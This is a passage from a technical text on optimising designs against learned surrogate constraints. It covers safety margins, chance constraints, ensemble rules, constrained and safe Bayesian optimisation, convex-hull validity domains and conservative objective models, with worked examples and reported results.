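Suppose again that 1,000 cheap designs each break the limit by 1 unit, and that the surrogate's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without a margin, the surrogate almost certainly accepts at least one of them. With a margin of 0.5, it accepts a design only if the error reaches 1.5 units, or three standard deviations, but the probability that it accepts at least one is still 74%. A margin of 1.0 raises the required error to four standard deviations and lowers this probability to 3%.

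A short argument gives the margin for any number of designs. The probability that one normal error with standard deviation σ exceeds m is at most exp(−m²/(2σ²)). The probability that at least one of N errors exceeds m is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, so it is at most

N·exp(−m²/(2σ²))

Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for m gives

m = σ√(2 ln(N/δ))

With this margin, the probability that every accepted design is feasible is at least 1 − δ, whether or not the errors are correlated. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same factor, √(2 ln(N/δ)), for confidence intervals that must hold for N options at once.

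The table gives margins for σ = 0.5 and a risk of 5%. The exact margins assume independent errors.

| Number of infeasible designs, N | Exact margin if each breaks the limit by 1 | Exact margin if each only just breaks it | Margin from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 1.94 | 2.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 2.90 |

The margin grows only with √(ln N), so a search over a thousand times as many designs needs a margin about a third larger. The margin is proportional to σ, so halving the surrogate's error halves it. If the errors are strongly correlated, the formula gives a larger margin than necessary, and the effective number of designs is a better value for N.

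### The feasible designs that a margin rejects

A margin also rejects designs that would have worked. With the same errors, the probability that the surrogate accepts a truly feasible design depends on how much room the design really has:

| True room to spare | No margin | Margin of 0.5 | Margin of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 84% | 50% |
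| 2.0 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% |

A safety margin is most likely to reject designs close to the limit, and the cheapest feasible design is usually one of them. If each extra unit of benzene costs 3, a margin of 2 adds about 6 to the price of the reactor, even when the surrogate is right.

A constant margin has this drawback everywhere, even where the surrogate has plenty of data. It can also be too small where data are scarce. Thind and colleagues prove that a constant margin can cover the residual at nearly all random designs and still fail at every design the optimiser returns. A better margin varies with the uncertainty at each design.

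### A chance constraint for noise

If units built to the same design vary, the engineer may require that a given share of them meet the limit. This is a *chance constraint*. For normally distributed scatter with standard deviation σ_aleatoric(x), at least 90% of units meet the limit exactly when

h(x) + 1.28·σ_aleatoric(x) ≤ 0

The multiplier z is 1.64 if 95% of units must meet the limit and 2.33 if 99% must. When a unit has to meet several limits, a simple method is to divide the permitted risk among them. With five limits and a total risk of 10%, each limit gets 2%, so z rises to 2.05. This is safe but usually stricter than necessary, because a unit that breaks one limit often breaks others too.

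Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, measured how much such margins worsen the objective value when the response is known and only the noise is uncertain. They studied the problems of choosing items to pack, matching pairs and finding a shortest path. They checked every solution on a million simulated scenarios, each a random draw of the uncertain quantities.

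Adding a multiple of the standard deviation, with the risk divided among the limits, gave a feasible solution every time, but the average objective was 1.6% to 7.5% worse than the best feasible one that any method found. The usual alternative is to draw 1,000 scenarios and find the best solution that meets the limits in the required share of them. With a required probability of 99%, none of this method's solutions to the two larger sizes of packing problem was feasible on the million fresh scenarios. The 1,000 scenarios act as data, and the optimiser selects solutions that happen to break the limits in few of them.

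Dumouchelle and colleagues' own method tries many margins and checks the resulting solutions on a separate set of a million scenarios. Its solutions were on average within 0.04% of the best objective found, though a few fell just short of the required probability. Choosing the best of N checked solutions is itself a selection, so a second version raises the required probability by √(ln(N/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of scenarios. With 1,000 solutions, a million scenarios and δ = 5%, the increase is only 0.22 percentage points. The second version's solutions were always feasible and on average at most 0.64% worse than the best objective found.

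The correction is this small because simulating a scenario takes almost no computation. Engineers can tune the margin for noise this way if they know the noise distribution. Tuning a margin for the surrogate's own error requires the oracle, and each check requires an expensive test.

### Separate terms for noise and ignorance

The chance constraint uses the true average response h(x), but the engineer has only the prediction ĥ(x) and an epistemic standard deviation. Adding a second term gives the full conservative constraint:

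ĥ(x) + z·σ_aleatoric(x) + κ·σ_epistemic(x) ≤ 0

The multiplier z sets the share of units that must meet the limit, and the multiplier κ sets how confident the engineer must be that the design achieves that share. If the posterior is normal and correctly estimated, z = 1.28 and κ = 2 give at least 97.7% confidence that at least 90% of units will meet the limit.

A simpler rule pools both kinds of uncertainty into one standard deviation and requires ĥ(x) + 1.28·σ_total(x) ≤ 0. The two rules disagree about the earlier designs A and B, which have the same prediction and the same total uncertainty but opposite shares of noise and ignorance:

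| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Margin for noise, 1.28·σ_aleatoric | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Margin for ignorance, 2·σ_epistemic | 0.56 | 1.50 |
| Split rule | −0.08, accept | +0.26, reject |
| Pooled rule, with a margin of 1.28 × 0.8 | −0.58, accept | −0.58, accept |

The split rule is stricter overall, which explains part of the difference. But no pooled multiplier can separate the two designs, because their totals are identical. The pooled rule requires a 90% chance that the next unit works, and both designs easily meet this. The split rule also limits the chance that more than 10% of a design's units would fail. With κ = 2 the limit is 2.3%, so A passes at 1.1% and B fails at 4.9%.

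Another reason to keep the terms separate is that the optimiser can exploit epistemic errors but not scatter, so a longer search may need a larger κ but never a larger z. If a search makes 1,000 independent predictions of designs that only just miss the requirement, κ must be 3.9 to keep the risk of accepting any of them at 5%. Design A then also fails, with a total of +0.45. Its uncertainty is equivalent to having seven tests, and about 21 would make it acceptable again if their average stayed at −1.6.

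### Requiring most of an ensemble to accept

Maragno and colleagues build the margin from an ensemble without calculating a standard deviation. They fit P models to resampled data and accept a design only if at most a share α of them predict a violation. With α = 0, they accept a design only if no model predicts a violation.

The optimiser needs this rule in the form of inequalities. Let yᵢ be the prediction of model i, let τ be the largest permitted value, and let vᵢ be a variable that is either 0 or 1. The constraints are

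yᵢ ≤ τ + M(1 − vᵢ) for every model i

(v₁ + … + v_P)/P ≥ 1 − α

Model i must meet the limit when vᵢ = 1, and the constant M is large enough to remove the limit when vᵢ = 0. The second inequality ensures that enough models meet the limit. If α = 0, every vᵢ equals 1 and the optimiser does not need these variables.

For normally distributed predictions, α corresponds roughly to a value of κ. The highest of 25 predictions lies on average 1.97 standard deviations above their mean, so α = 0 is similar to κ = 2. With α = 0.5, up to 12 of the 25 predictions may exceed the limit, so the median prediction has to meet it, which amounts to no margin. Adding models while keeping α = 0 makes the rule stricter, because the highest prediction tends to rise with the number of models.

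Maragno and colleagues tested the rule on food-aid baskets with a minimum palatability of 0.5, using 25 decision trees, 1,000 simulated baskets and 100 sets of prices. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0 raised the true palatability of the selected baskets by 11.3% and their cost by 2.5%. Violations also became fewer and smaller. Predicted palatability rose by 20.8%, almost twice as much as true palatability, so the optimiser still selected baskets that the models overrated.

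An ensemble can also combine different types of model, which may protect against an error that all models of one type share. In the same case study, a mixture of six types gave an average palatability of 0.57 at a cost of 1,313. Ten neural networks gave 0.587 at the same cost when up to a quarter of them were allowed to reject the basket, so mixing types brought no clear benefit here.

Solving time depends heavily on the type of model. With 25 copies of the model, the solver took an average of 7 seconds for single decision trees and about half a minute for neural networks. It took 45 minutes for random forests and 133 minutes for gradient-boosted trees, both of which already combine many trees. These averages include a few very slow cases, the slowest of which took 35 hours. With a four-hour limit, the solver still found the proven optimum in 95% of the random-forest cases and 82% of the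 boosted-tree cases. Ten models gave nearly the same trade-off between cost and palatability as 25 over most of the range, so a smaller ensemble is often enough.

### Testing designs that will probably fail

An engineer who can test designs before committing to one has less need of a margin during the search. The standard method, *constrained Bayesian optimisation*, scores each untested design by how much it might improve on the best feasible design so far. If that design costs c*, and the surrogate predicts a cost of ĉ(x) with standard deviation σ_c(x), the *expected improvement* is

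EI(x) = (c* − ĉ(x))·Φ(u) + σ_c(x)·φ(u), where u = (c* − ĉ(x))/σ_c(x)

Here Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. An improvement counts only if the design is feasible, so the method multiplies EI(x) by the probability of feasibility. If the constraint errors are independent and normal, this probability is the product of Φ(−ĥ_k(x)/σ_k(x)) over all constraints k. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Active Learning of Unknown Constraints* (Zhang, Zhu and Chen, 2023) traces this idea to work by Schonlau and colleagues in 1998.

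Suppose the best feasible reactor so far costs 100 and the cost of any reactor is known exactly. One candidate costs 99 and is almost certainly feasible, so its score is about 1. Another costs 90 but has a predicted constraint value of +0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.75. Its probability of feasibility is 25%, so its score is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The method tests the second candidate, even though it will probably fail. The conservative constraint with κ = 2 would reject that design, since 0.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 2, which is well above the limit of 0.

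This score is low for designs that lie on several limits at once, and the best design is often one of them. According to *Fast and Accurate Bayesian Optimization with Pre-trained Transformers for Constrained Engineering Problems* (2024), the combined probability is close to zero at the edge of the feasible region. If the surrogates predict that a design lies exactly on five limits, its probability of feasibility is 1/32, so it needs 32 times the expected improvement of a certainly feasible design to get the same score.

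The score also requires a feasible design to improve on. One solution is to use the design with the best predicted performance among those with at least, say, a 95% probability of being feasible. As *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (2015) points out, there may be no such design at first. The search then aims only for feasibility and doesn't use the information already gathered about cost.

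Zhang and colleagues reduce uncertainty about the limits more deliberately. They use confidence bounds to sort designs into those that almost certainly meet a limit, those that almost certainly break it and those still undecided. They discard the second group, along with designs whose most optimistic value is worse than the pessimistic value of a known good design. They then test either an undecided design with a wide interval or a design that may improve the objective, whichever scores higher.

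Gramacy and Lee instead score a test by how much it would reduce the expected improvement remaining at other designs, with more weight on designs that are likely to be feasible. A test of an infeasible design can therefore score well if it reduces uncertainty about feasible designs nearby.

Once the test budget runs out, the engineer has to choose a design and needs a cautious rule again. Wang Lin, Ungredda and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimisation*, choose the design with the highest product of predicted value and probability of feasibility, which treats an infeasible design as worth zero. Under this rule, a design worth 10 with a 60% chance of feasibility beats one worth 5 with a 99% chance, by 6 to 4.95. If an infeasible design is instead worth −100, the expected values become −34 and 3.95, and the safer design is far better. Wang Lin and colleagues note that an expert in the application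 is often best placed to set the penalty for infeasibility.

### Safe exploration with SafeOpt

Sometimes even a test must not break the limit, for example when it could injure a patient or wreck a robot. *SafeOpt*, an algorithm from 2015, is designed for this setting. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain how it works. The engineer supplies at least one design known to be safe and a number L, the fastest rate at which the constraint value can change with distance. At each step, the algorithm:

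1. calculates an upper bound on the constraint value, ĥ(x) + β·σ(x), for every design;
2. adds a design x′ to the safe set if some safe design x, at a distance d from x′, satisfies ĥ(x) + β·σ(x) + L·d ≤ 0;
3. finds the safe designs that could be the best one and those whose testing could enlarge the safe set;
4. tests whichever of these has the widest confidence interval.

For example, if the upper bound on the constraint value for a design is −1 and the value changes by at most 2 per centimetre, every design within half a centimetre of it is safe. The safe set grows outwards in this way, so the search cannot cross an unsafe region to reach a better design on the other side. The original algorithm uses one function as both objective and safety measure. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends it to several separate limits for tuning robots.

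SafeOpt is mathematically guaranteed to be safe with high probability, provided that β is at least the *norm* of the true response plus a term for noise. The norm measures how irregular the response is relative to the kernel, and nobody knows it for an untested response. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that too high a bound on the norm makes the search overly cautious, while too low a bound can lead to unsafe tests.

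In practice, programmers have simply set β to 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues tried β = 2 on 100 random functions whose kernel was known exactly. On average, the true function left the confidence band at one or more points in 27% of datasets, though this rate varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, and 2,862 of those runs tested at least one unsafe design. A multiplier of 2 covers about 95% of cases at a single design, but safety requires the bound to hold at every design and every step. The constant margin grows with √(ln N) for the same reason.

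Later algorithms try to avoid needing a known norm. *PACSBO* estimates it from the data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm of this kind. Fiedler and colleagues instead base safety only on L and a limit on the noise. An engineer can more easily judge how fast a temperature or pressure can change than guess a norm. But estimating L from tests would be circular, because those tests would already have to be safe.

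SafeOpt is also the wrong choice when failures are tolerable. Fiedler and colleagues give the example of a robot that can crash without damage. Accepting a few crashes allows bolder exploration, which can lead to a better final design.

### The case for pessimism

Offline, the usual argument for pessimism is a short proof, which *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) sets out. Let g(x) be the true value of a design, and let L(x) be a lower bound that holds for every design. The engineer picks the design x̂ with the highest lower bound. If x* is the best design, then

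g(x*) − g(x̂) ≤ g(x*) − L(x̂) ≤ g(x*) − L(x*)

The first step holds because g(x̂) is at least L(x̂), and the second holds because no design has a higher lower bound than x̂. The engineer therefore loses at most the gap between the best design's true value and that design's lower bound. Large uncertainty about other designs does no harm, because it lowers their lower bounds and so keeps them from being selected.

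This guarantee is good only if the data cover the best design well. Xiao and colleagues compared three rules for choosing from a fixed dataset, which pick the option with the highest lower bound (the pessimistic rule), the highest average or the highest upper bound (the optimistic rule). In the worst case, all three perform equally well up to a logarithmic factor. The pessimistic rule does well when the data include many results for at least one good option. The optimistic rule does well when the bad options have been tested thoroughly, because an untested option is then likely to be better.

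The conditions that favour pessimism are more common. If a random half of ten options have plenty of data, the pessimistic rule has a smaller regret bound than the optimistic one in at least 99.6% of cases. Xiao and colleagues also justify pessimism with a criterion that allows more regret when the best option's value is hard to estimate. But they prove that no rule is best in every problem, and adopting that criterion is a choice. *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty* (2025) finds that picking the option with the highest average achieves the best possible worst-case rate, which weakens the claim that offline decisions always call for pessimism.

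These results measure only the value lost by choosing a worse option. A learned constraint adds a separate penalty for failure, and this makes the case for a margin much stronger. Recall that a doubtful design that saves d if it works and loses K if it fails is worth choosing only if its probability of failure is below d/(d + K). For a noise-free response with a correct normal posterior, this is the same as using the conservative constraint with

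κ = Φ⁻¹(K/(d + K))

For a saving of 4 and a loss of 100, as might apply to an irreversible decision, κ is 1.77, so the engineer should keep a safety margin. If a failure only means running one more test, a loss of 1, κ is −0.84, and the engineer should try designs that the surrogate predicts will break the limit.

Many projects fall between these cases because the engineer can run a few more tests. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) predicts that pessimism works better when few trials remain and optimism when there are many, and that the number of trials at which optimism becomes better depends on the problem. Neither approach was better in all of the paper's comparisons, and it proposes an algorithm that shifts between them.

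### Choosing κ

The cost formula gives the right κ only when the posterior is correct. The length of the search then does not matter, because selection does not bias a correct posterior. If the surrogate's uncertainty estimate is half the true uncertainty, κ has to double. If its predictions are unbiased but its posterior is not correct, κ also has to grow with the number of independent errors that the search can exploit.

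| Situation | κ |
|---|---|
| Saving of 4, failure costs 1, correct posterior | −0.84 |
| Saving of 4, failure costs 4, correct posterior | 0 |
| Saving of 4, failure costs 100, correct posterior | 1.77 |
| The same costs, but the reported uncertainty is half the true value | 3.54 |
| 1,000 independent, unbiased predictions at the limit, 5% risk of accepting any bad design | 3.9 |

The right value of κ may vary between designs even within one project. If another doubtful design in the same search saves 20 instead of 4, its κ is 0.97 instead of 1.77. Maragno and colleagues similarly conclude that the best settings for their ensemble rule depend on how much is at stake and how quickly the user needs an answer.

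*Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) proposes choosing a confidence level and converting it into a multiplier κ. A confidence level is easier to explain than a bare multiplier, but 97.7% corresponds to κ = 2 only if the errors are normal and the reported uncertainty is accurate. The paper also argues that the surrogate's error acts like aleatoric uncertainty once the surrogate is fixed, but the optimiser can still select for that error, which it cannot do with random scatter.

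*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) observes that the strength of such a safeguard has no intrinsic meaning in practice, so users have to try many values and measure the risk at each one. For a learned constraint, measuring the risk means running the oracle on selected designs. An engineer who can't do this can start from the cost formula and increase κ to allow for selection and for doubts about the surrogate's uncertainty.

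No value of κ helps where the surrogate's estimated epistemic uncertainty is wrongly zero, as in the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a peaked dose response with unlimited data.

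## Restricting the search and training pessimistic surrogates

An engineer who does not trust a surrogate's uncertainty estimates can guard against its errors in other ways. One is to confine the search to designs that resemble those in the data. Another is to train the surrogate to predict poor results where an optimiser would otherwise find overly optimistic predictions.

### Boxes, hulls and distances

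Confining the search adds one condition to the problem:

Minimise c(x) subject to ĥ(x) ≤ 0 and x ∈ V

The set V contains the designs for which the engineer trusts the surrogate. Many papers call it a *trust region*. Zhu and Burer prefer *validity domain* in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2025), because "trust region" has an older meaning in nonlinear optimisation.

The simplest choice is a *box*, which keeps each variable between its lowest and highest values in the data. A box doesn't restrict combinations of values, so if past reactors were hot or long but never both, it still allows a reactor that is both.

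The *convex hull* contains only weighted averages of past designs:

V = {x : x = Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ, Σᵢ λᵢ = 1, λᵢ ≥ 0}

Here xᵢ is a past design and λᵢ is its weight, which the optimiser chooses together with x. The conditions are linear, so a solver can use them without working out the faces of the hull, but they add one variable for each past design.

In an example with two design variables, each running from 0 to 10, the past designs form an L on a chart, with a column of dots from (1, 9) down to (1, 1) and a row from there to (9, 1). The box is the square between 1 and 9 on both axes, and its top right corner is 8 units from the nearest dot. The hull is the triangle that a rubber band around the dots would make. It excludes that corner but includes the point (5, 5) on its longest side, 4 units from the nearest dot. If the cheapest feasible design is at (0.5, 0.5), the hull excludes it, although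 a past design lies only 0.7 units away.

A limit on the distance to the nearest past design, minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ r, gives the opposite result. With r = 1, it allows (0.5, 0.5) and rejects (5, 5). But the allowed region is a collection of overlapping balls, which makes the solver's problem harder, and the limit depends on how the engineer scales the variables. Kim and colleagues use the average of this distance over a set of proposed designs as a measure of novelty, where higher is better. An engineer who cannot test the proposals has a reason to want a low average. In airfoil design, requiring a minimum confidence score from the *ShapeBench* surrogate could serve a similar purpose.

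Maragno and colleagues propose two changes to the hull. The first sorts the data into clusters and requires the design to lie in the hull of a single cluster. In the drawing, the column and the row would be separate clusters, and (5, 5) would be in neither hull. The second allows designs up to a distance ε outside the hull. An ε of 0.8 would admit (0.5, 0.5) but would still allow (5, 5).

Hulls exclude more good designs as the number of variables grows. Suppose there are 100 past designs with 30 independent variables. A new design from the same source stays within the observed range of any one variable with probability 99/101, so it falls outside at least one of the 30 ranges 45% of the time. The hull excludes even more designs because it lies within those ranges. The problem is worse still when the best design is in a corner. In the earlier example, the best design lay against five sides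 of a box, and all 1,000 random designs had a total gap of at least about 0.65. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of those designs, so its total gap cannot be smaller than the smallest of theirs. The hull therefore excludes the entire corner, including the best design.

### Food baskets and chemotherapy

Maragno and colleagues tested the hull on their food-aid problem, using 121,589 simulated baskets and 100 sets of costs. True palatability ranged from 0 to 1, and the required minimum was again 0.5. The table gives typical errors, which are the square roots of their reported mean squared errors.

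| Surrogate | Held-out baskets | Selected baskets, no hull | Selected baskets, with hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Decision tree | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Random forest | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Neural network | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Without the hull, four of the five surrogates had errors of about 0.5, the largest possible error for a prediction of 0.5 on this scale. Adding the hull brought the errors much closer to those on held-out baskets. It also increased solving time, from 0.5 to 60 seconds for the boosted trees. Splitting the data into 50 clusters and solving them in parallel cut the time by 89% and raised the cost by less than 0.25% on average.

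This is good evidence that extrapolation caused most of the error, but not that the selected baskets were palatable enough. The hull reduces the surrogate's errors but doesn't make them pessimistic, so baskets predicted to only just meet the palatability requirement can still fail. In a test of the enlarged hull, the average true palatability stayed around 0.5 for ε below 0.25. Since 0.5 is the requirement, many individual baskets could have fallen below it.

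The same researchers' chemotherapy study had far less data, with 320 groups of trial patients and 84 treatment variables. Some of these variables are 1 if the treatment includes a particular drug and 0 if it does not. A weighted average of zeros and ones can equal 0 or 1 only if every trial with a positive weight has that same value. The hull therefore allows only drug combinations that a past trial has used. This protects patients from untried combinations, but it also prevents the search from finding a better new one and may leave some groups with no acceptable treatment.

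### The extended validity domain

An ordinary hull checks the design but not the prediction. Zhu and Burer attach to each past design its recorded constraint value and cost, and take the hull of these longer lists of numbers. A new design qualifies only if one set of weights reproduces the design, its predicted constraint value and its cost:

(x, ĥ(x), c(x)) = Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ, h(xᵢ), c(xᵢ))

They normally include only past designs that were feasible. When the surrogate predicts the objective, its prediction takes the place of c(x).

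In their illustration, the task is to minimise (x − 1.75)² for x between 0 and 4. The surrogate is a straight line, 0.5x − 0.41, fitted to exact results at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3.

| Limit on the search | Selected x | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.41 | 3.06 |
| Hull | 1 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Extended hull | 1.375 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The best possible value is 0, so the extended hull estimates the optimum less accurately than the hull does, but it gives a better design. Its prediction is also pessimistic because the true curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. Every weighted average of exact results therefore lies on or above the curve, so the extended hull allows no prediction that is too low.

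The same argument applies to a learned constraint. If h is convex and the data are exact, no falsely feasible design can qualify. For the reactor, h is convex if the benzene flow has diminishing returns in every direction. If h is concave instead, every prediction that qualifies is either correct or optimistic.

The extended hull also corrects the error in the earlier example of fitting a straight line to a dose response with a sharp peak. An ordinary hull or a distance limit does not help there, because past doses cover the whole range. With a peak of 100 at a dose of 0.99, the extended hull moves the selected dose from 1 to 0.9901, where the line's prediction and the true outcome are both 98.5.

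Zhu and Burer ran 37,800 experiments with learned objectives, using seven standard test functions of 2 to 10 variables and 500 to 1,500 random designs. In over 60% of these experiments, the extended hull gave a smaller prediction error at the selected design than the ordinary hull did. They also tested a learned constraint by minimising a linear objective over a ball of radius 1. They trained a neural network on 1,000 noisy results to predict the distance from the centre. The table gives median errors over 100 runs, relative to those with a box. The enlargements are percentages of the diameter of the design space.

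| Limit on the search | Violation, 5 variables | Error in optimal cost, 5 variables | Violation, 10 variables | Error in optimal cost, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hull | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Extended hull | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Extended hull, enlarged by 5% | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Extended hull, enlarged by 10% | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

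The extended hull removed the typical violation but kept the search too far from the best feasible cost. The ball test suits this method because its constraint is convex. Enlarging the hull by 5% had no useful effect in a second test, which set prices for two products under a cap on total demand, although it looks ideal in this one. In the pricing test, the plain extended hull had 11% of the box's median violation but almost 11 times its error in optimal revenue, and both enlarged versions performed like the box. An engineer without an oracle could not have known which enlargement to use.

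In a third study, of avocado prices, predicted weekly profit was $45.8 million with only a $2 price cap, $39.5 million with a box, $38.0 million with a hull and $32.5 million with the extended hull. The choice of limit changed the forecast by almost a third, and the study had no oracle to show which figure was closest to the truth.

### Fitting local surrogates as the search moves

The region can also move with the search. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* fits a new surrogate around each design that the search reaches. The algorithm works as follows:

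1. It takes the past designs nearest to the current one and fits models of increasing complexity, until the error on held-out neighbours stops falling.
2. It adds more neighbours and repeats the fitting, until that no longer reduces the error.
3. It finds the best design inside the hull of the neighbours it used, moves there and starts again.

The synthetic test mentioned earlier minimises x₀ subject to 100(x₂ − x₁²)² + (1 − x₁)² ≤ x₀. The left-hand side is never negative, so the best feasible value of x₀ is 0. The data were 100 random designs, whose constraint values included noise with a standard deviation of 1. Optimising against a fifth-degree polynomial fitted to all 100 gave a design with x₀ = −11,614, which violates the constraint by about 32,293. The local search produced 30 designs, each from a surrogate fitted to between 30 and 78 data points. One of the best had x₀ = 0.05 and met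 the constraint with 0.03 to spare, while another violated it by only 0.06.

Only 6 of the 30 local designs were feasible, and one broke the limit by 974. The surrogate behind that design fitted its 30 data points almost perfectly but predicted held-out neighbours badly. Of the 16 designs whose surrogates had a relative held-out error below 0.15, 10 still broke the limit, mostly by less than the noise in a single result. The design from the surrogate with the lowest held-out error broke the limit by 1.0.

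Held-out error among the neighbours is therefore a useful warning but not a reliable way to pick the final design. The threshold of 0.15 was specific to this example. The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of local fitting, because the paper describes a hull limit for the local searches but none for the global one. In a food-basket problem, the local search used simple decision trees fitted to 600 to 1,200 baskets at a time and found the same basket as a search using a neural network fitted to all 5,000.

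### Conservative objective models

Instead of keeping the optimiser away from flattering errors, Trabucco and colleagues try to remove them in training. Their method, *conservative objective models*, is for a learned objective that the engineer wants to maximise. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a design x₀ from the data and climb the current surrogate from there for 50 gradient steps, ending at x_T.
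2. Adjust the network's weights to lower the prediction at x_T, raise the prediction at x₀ and reduce the squared error on the data.
3. Return to step 1 with the adjusted surrogate, whose flattering errors may now be elsewhere.

After training, the optimiser starts at the best design in the data and climbs the surrogate for the same number of steps. The training objective to minimise is

½·E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α·(E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)])

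E_D is an average over the data, E_μ is an average over the designs where the climbs end, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. The term in brackets is a difference, so lowering every prediction by the same amount does not reduce it. Training can reduce it only by lowering the predictions at the ends of the climbs relative to those on the data.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that the results are exact, the surrogate can take any value at each design, and the distribution of end points stays fixed. Let p_D(x) be the share of the data at x and p_μ(x) the share of climbs that end there. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

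f̂(x) = f(x) + α·(1 − p_μ(x)/p_D(x))

The surrogate underestimates designs that are more common among the climbs' end points than in the data, and overestimates those that are less common. Suppose 10% of the data are unusual designs and the rest are ordinary, but half the climbs end at unusual designs. Predictions are then too low by 4α for unusual designs and too high by 0.44α for ordinary ones. Averaged over the end points, they are too low by 1.78α. The average prediction over the end points is never too high, because the average of p_μ/p_D over those points is at least 1.

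Trabucco and colleagues prove a similar bound for neural networks, E_μ[f̂(x)] ≤ E_μ[f(x)], under several conditions:

- The true response and the surrogate both have limited slopes, and the surrogate's limit is sufficiently larger.
- The network behaves like a very wide one, whose output changes almost linearly as training adjusts its weights.
- Random noise gives each climb some chance of reaching any design.
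- The weight α is large enough.

The bound is an average over many starting points, so it does not guarantee that the prediction for one selected design is pessimistic. The final search starts from a single design and takes no more steps than the training climbs. For this search, the bound needs an extra allowance that depends on the surrogate's slope and on the distance to the other end points.

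Choosing α is difficult without an oracle, so the researchers cap the bracketed difference at τ and have the algorithm adjust α to stay within the cap. After rescaling the results to a standard deviation of 1, they used τ = 0.5 for all continuous problems, so the average prediction at the end points could exceed the average on the data by at most half a standard deviation.

On seven benchmark tasks, the method had an average normalised score of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, which maximised the average prediction of an ensemble. But each method could propose 128 designs and was scored only on the best one, as judged by the oracle. On at least three tasks, the method's median proposal was worse than the best design already in the data. For a robot controller, the median scored 0.375 and the best existing design scored 1.0. The median is more relevant to an engineer who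 can build only one design.

### The state of offline optimisation

Kim and colleagues review a field that has many methods but few dependable ways to compare them. Some methods train more cautious surrogates, while others use generative models to propose designs that resemble good ones in the data. Most protein-design benchmarks use a learned model as the oracle, so a method can score well by finding designs whose quality the oracle also overestimates. The number of gradient steps is hard to choose because holding out data to tune it may sacrifice some of the best designs. The review formulates problems with one or several objectives but no learned constraints, so its success scores do not measure how often a selected design would violate a constraint.

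Ordinary predictive accuracy is not enough to find the best design. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a result by Balkanski and Singer about convex functions with values between 0 and 1. For one class of these functions, a model can learn to predict the value of almost every design accurately, and an optimiser that knows the function can minimise it efficiently. Yet with a realistic number of random samples, no algorithm can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, because the samples do not reveal the pattern that determines the best design.

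Qian and colleagues prove that, in several settings, it is enough for the surrogate to be accurate at every design the optimiser evaluates. One setting is greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the item with the largest predicted benefit, in problems where each item adds less as the set grows. When choosing ten items, such as sensor locations, greedy selection with exact values is guaranteed at least 65% of the best possible benefit. By their formula, the guarantee falls to 59% if predictions along the search path can be wrong by 1%, and to 30% if they can be wrong by 10%. Whether the accuracy condition holds depends on the optimiser as well as the surrogate, and an engineer cannot confirm it from a random held-out sample.

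Their own method builds sequences of improving designs from past data and trains a generative model to continue them. It had the best average rank, 3.1, among 25 methods on five benchmark tasks, but it did not win on every task. Kim and colleagues report in their review that surrogates trained to rank designs are more robust than those trained to minimise squared error, which supports the ranking approach that Lyu and colleagues recommend.

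### Choosing between restriction and pessimistic training

A validity domain relies on the surrogate being accurate near the data, whichever optimiser the engineer uses, whereas conservative training relies on the final search resembling the climbs used in training. A solver that finds the surrogate's exact optimum over the whole design space could reach a design whose predicted performance is too good and that no climb from the data reached during training. Restricting the search to a box or hull around the data as well reduces this risk.

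Restricting the search to a hull rules out every design beyond the data, however good, but leaves the predictions inside unchanged. Conservative training allows some extrapolation but distorts the predictions, so the engineer can no longer read them as best estimates of performance. It may also leave the optimiser's choice unchanged. In the dose example, lowering the prediction at a dose of 1 makes the line less steep, but the optimiser still picks that dose until the slope reaches zero.

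With sparse data, a hull can be too small to be useful. Twenty past designs with 30 variables span at most a 19-dimensional slice of the design space, so their hull has no volume. Changing one variable on its own will almost always lead out of it. If none of the 20 designs was feasible, an extended hull built from feasible designs is empty. Clustering makes the problem worse because it divides these few designs among smaller hulls.

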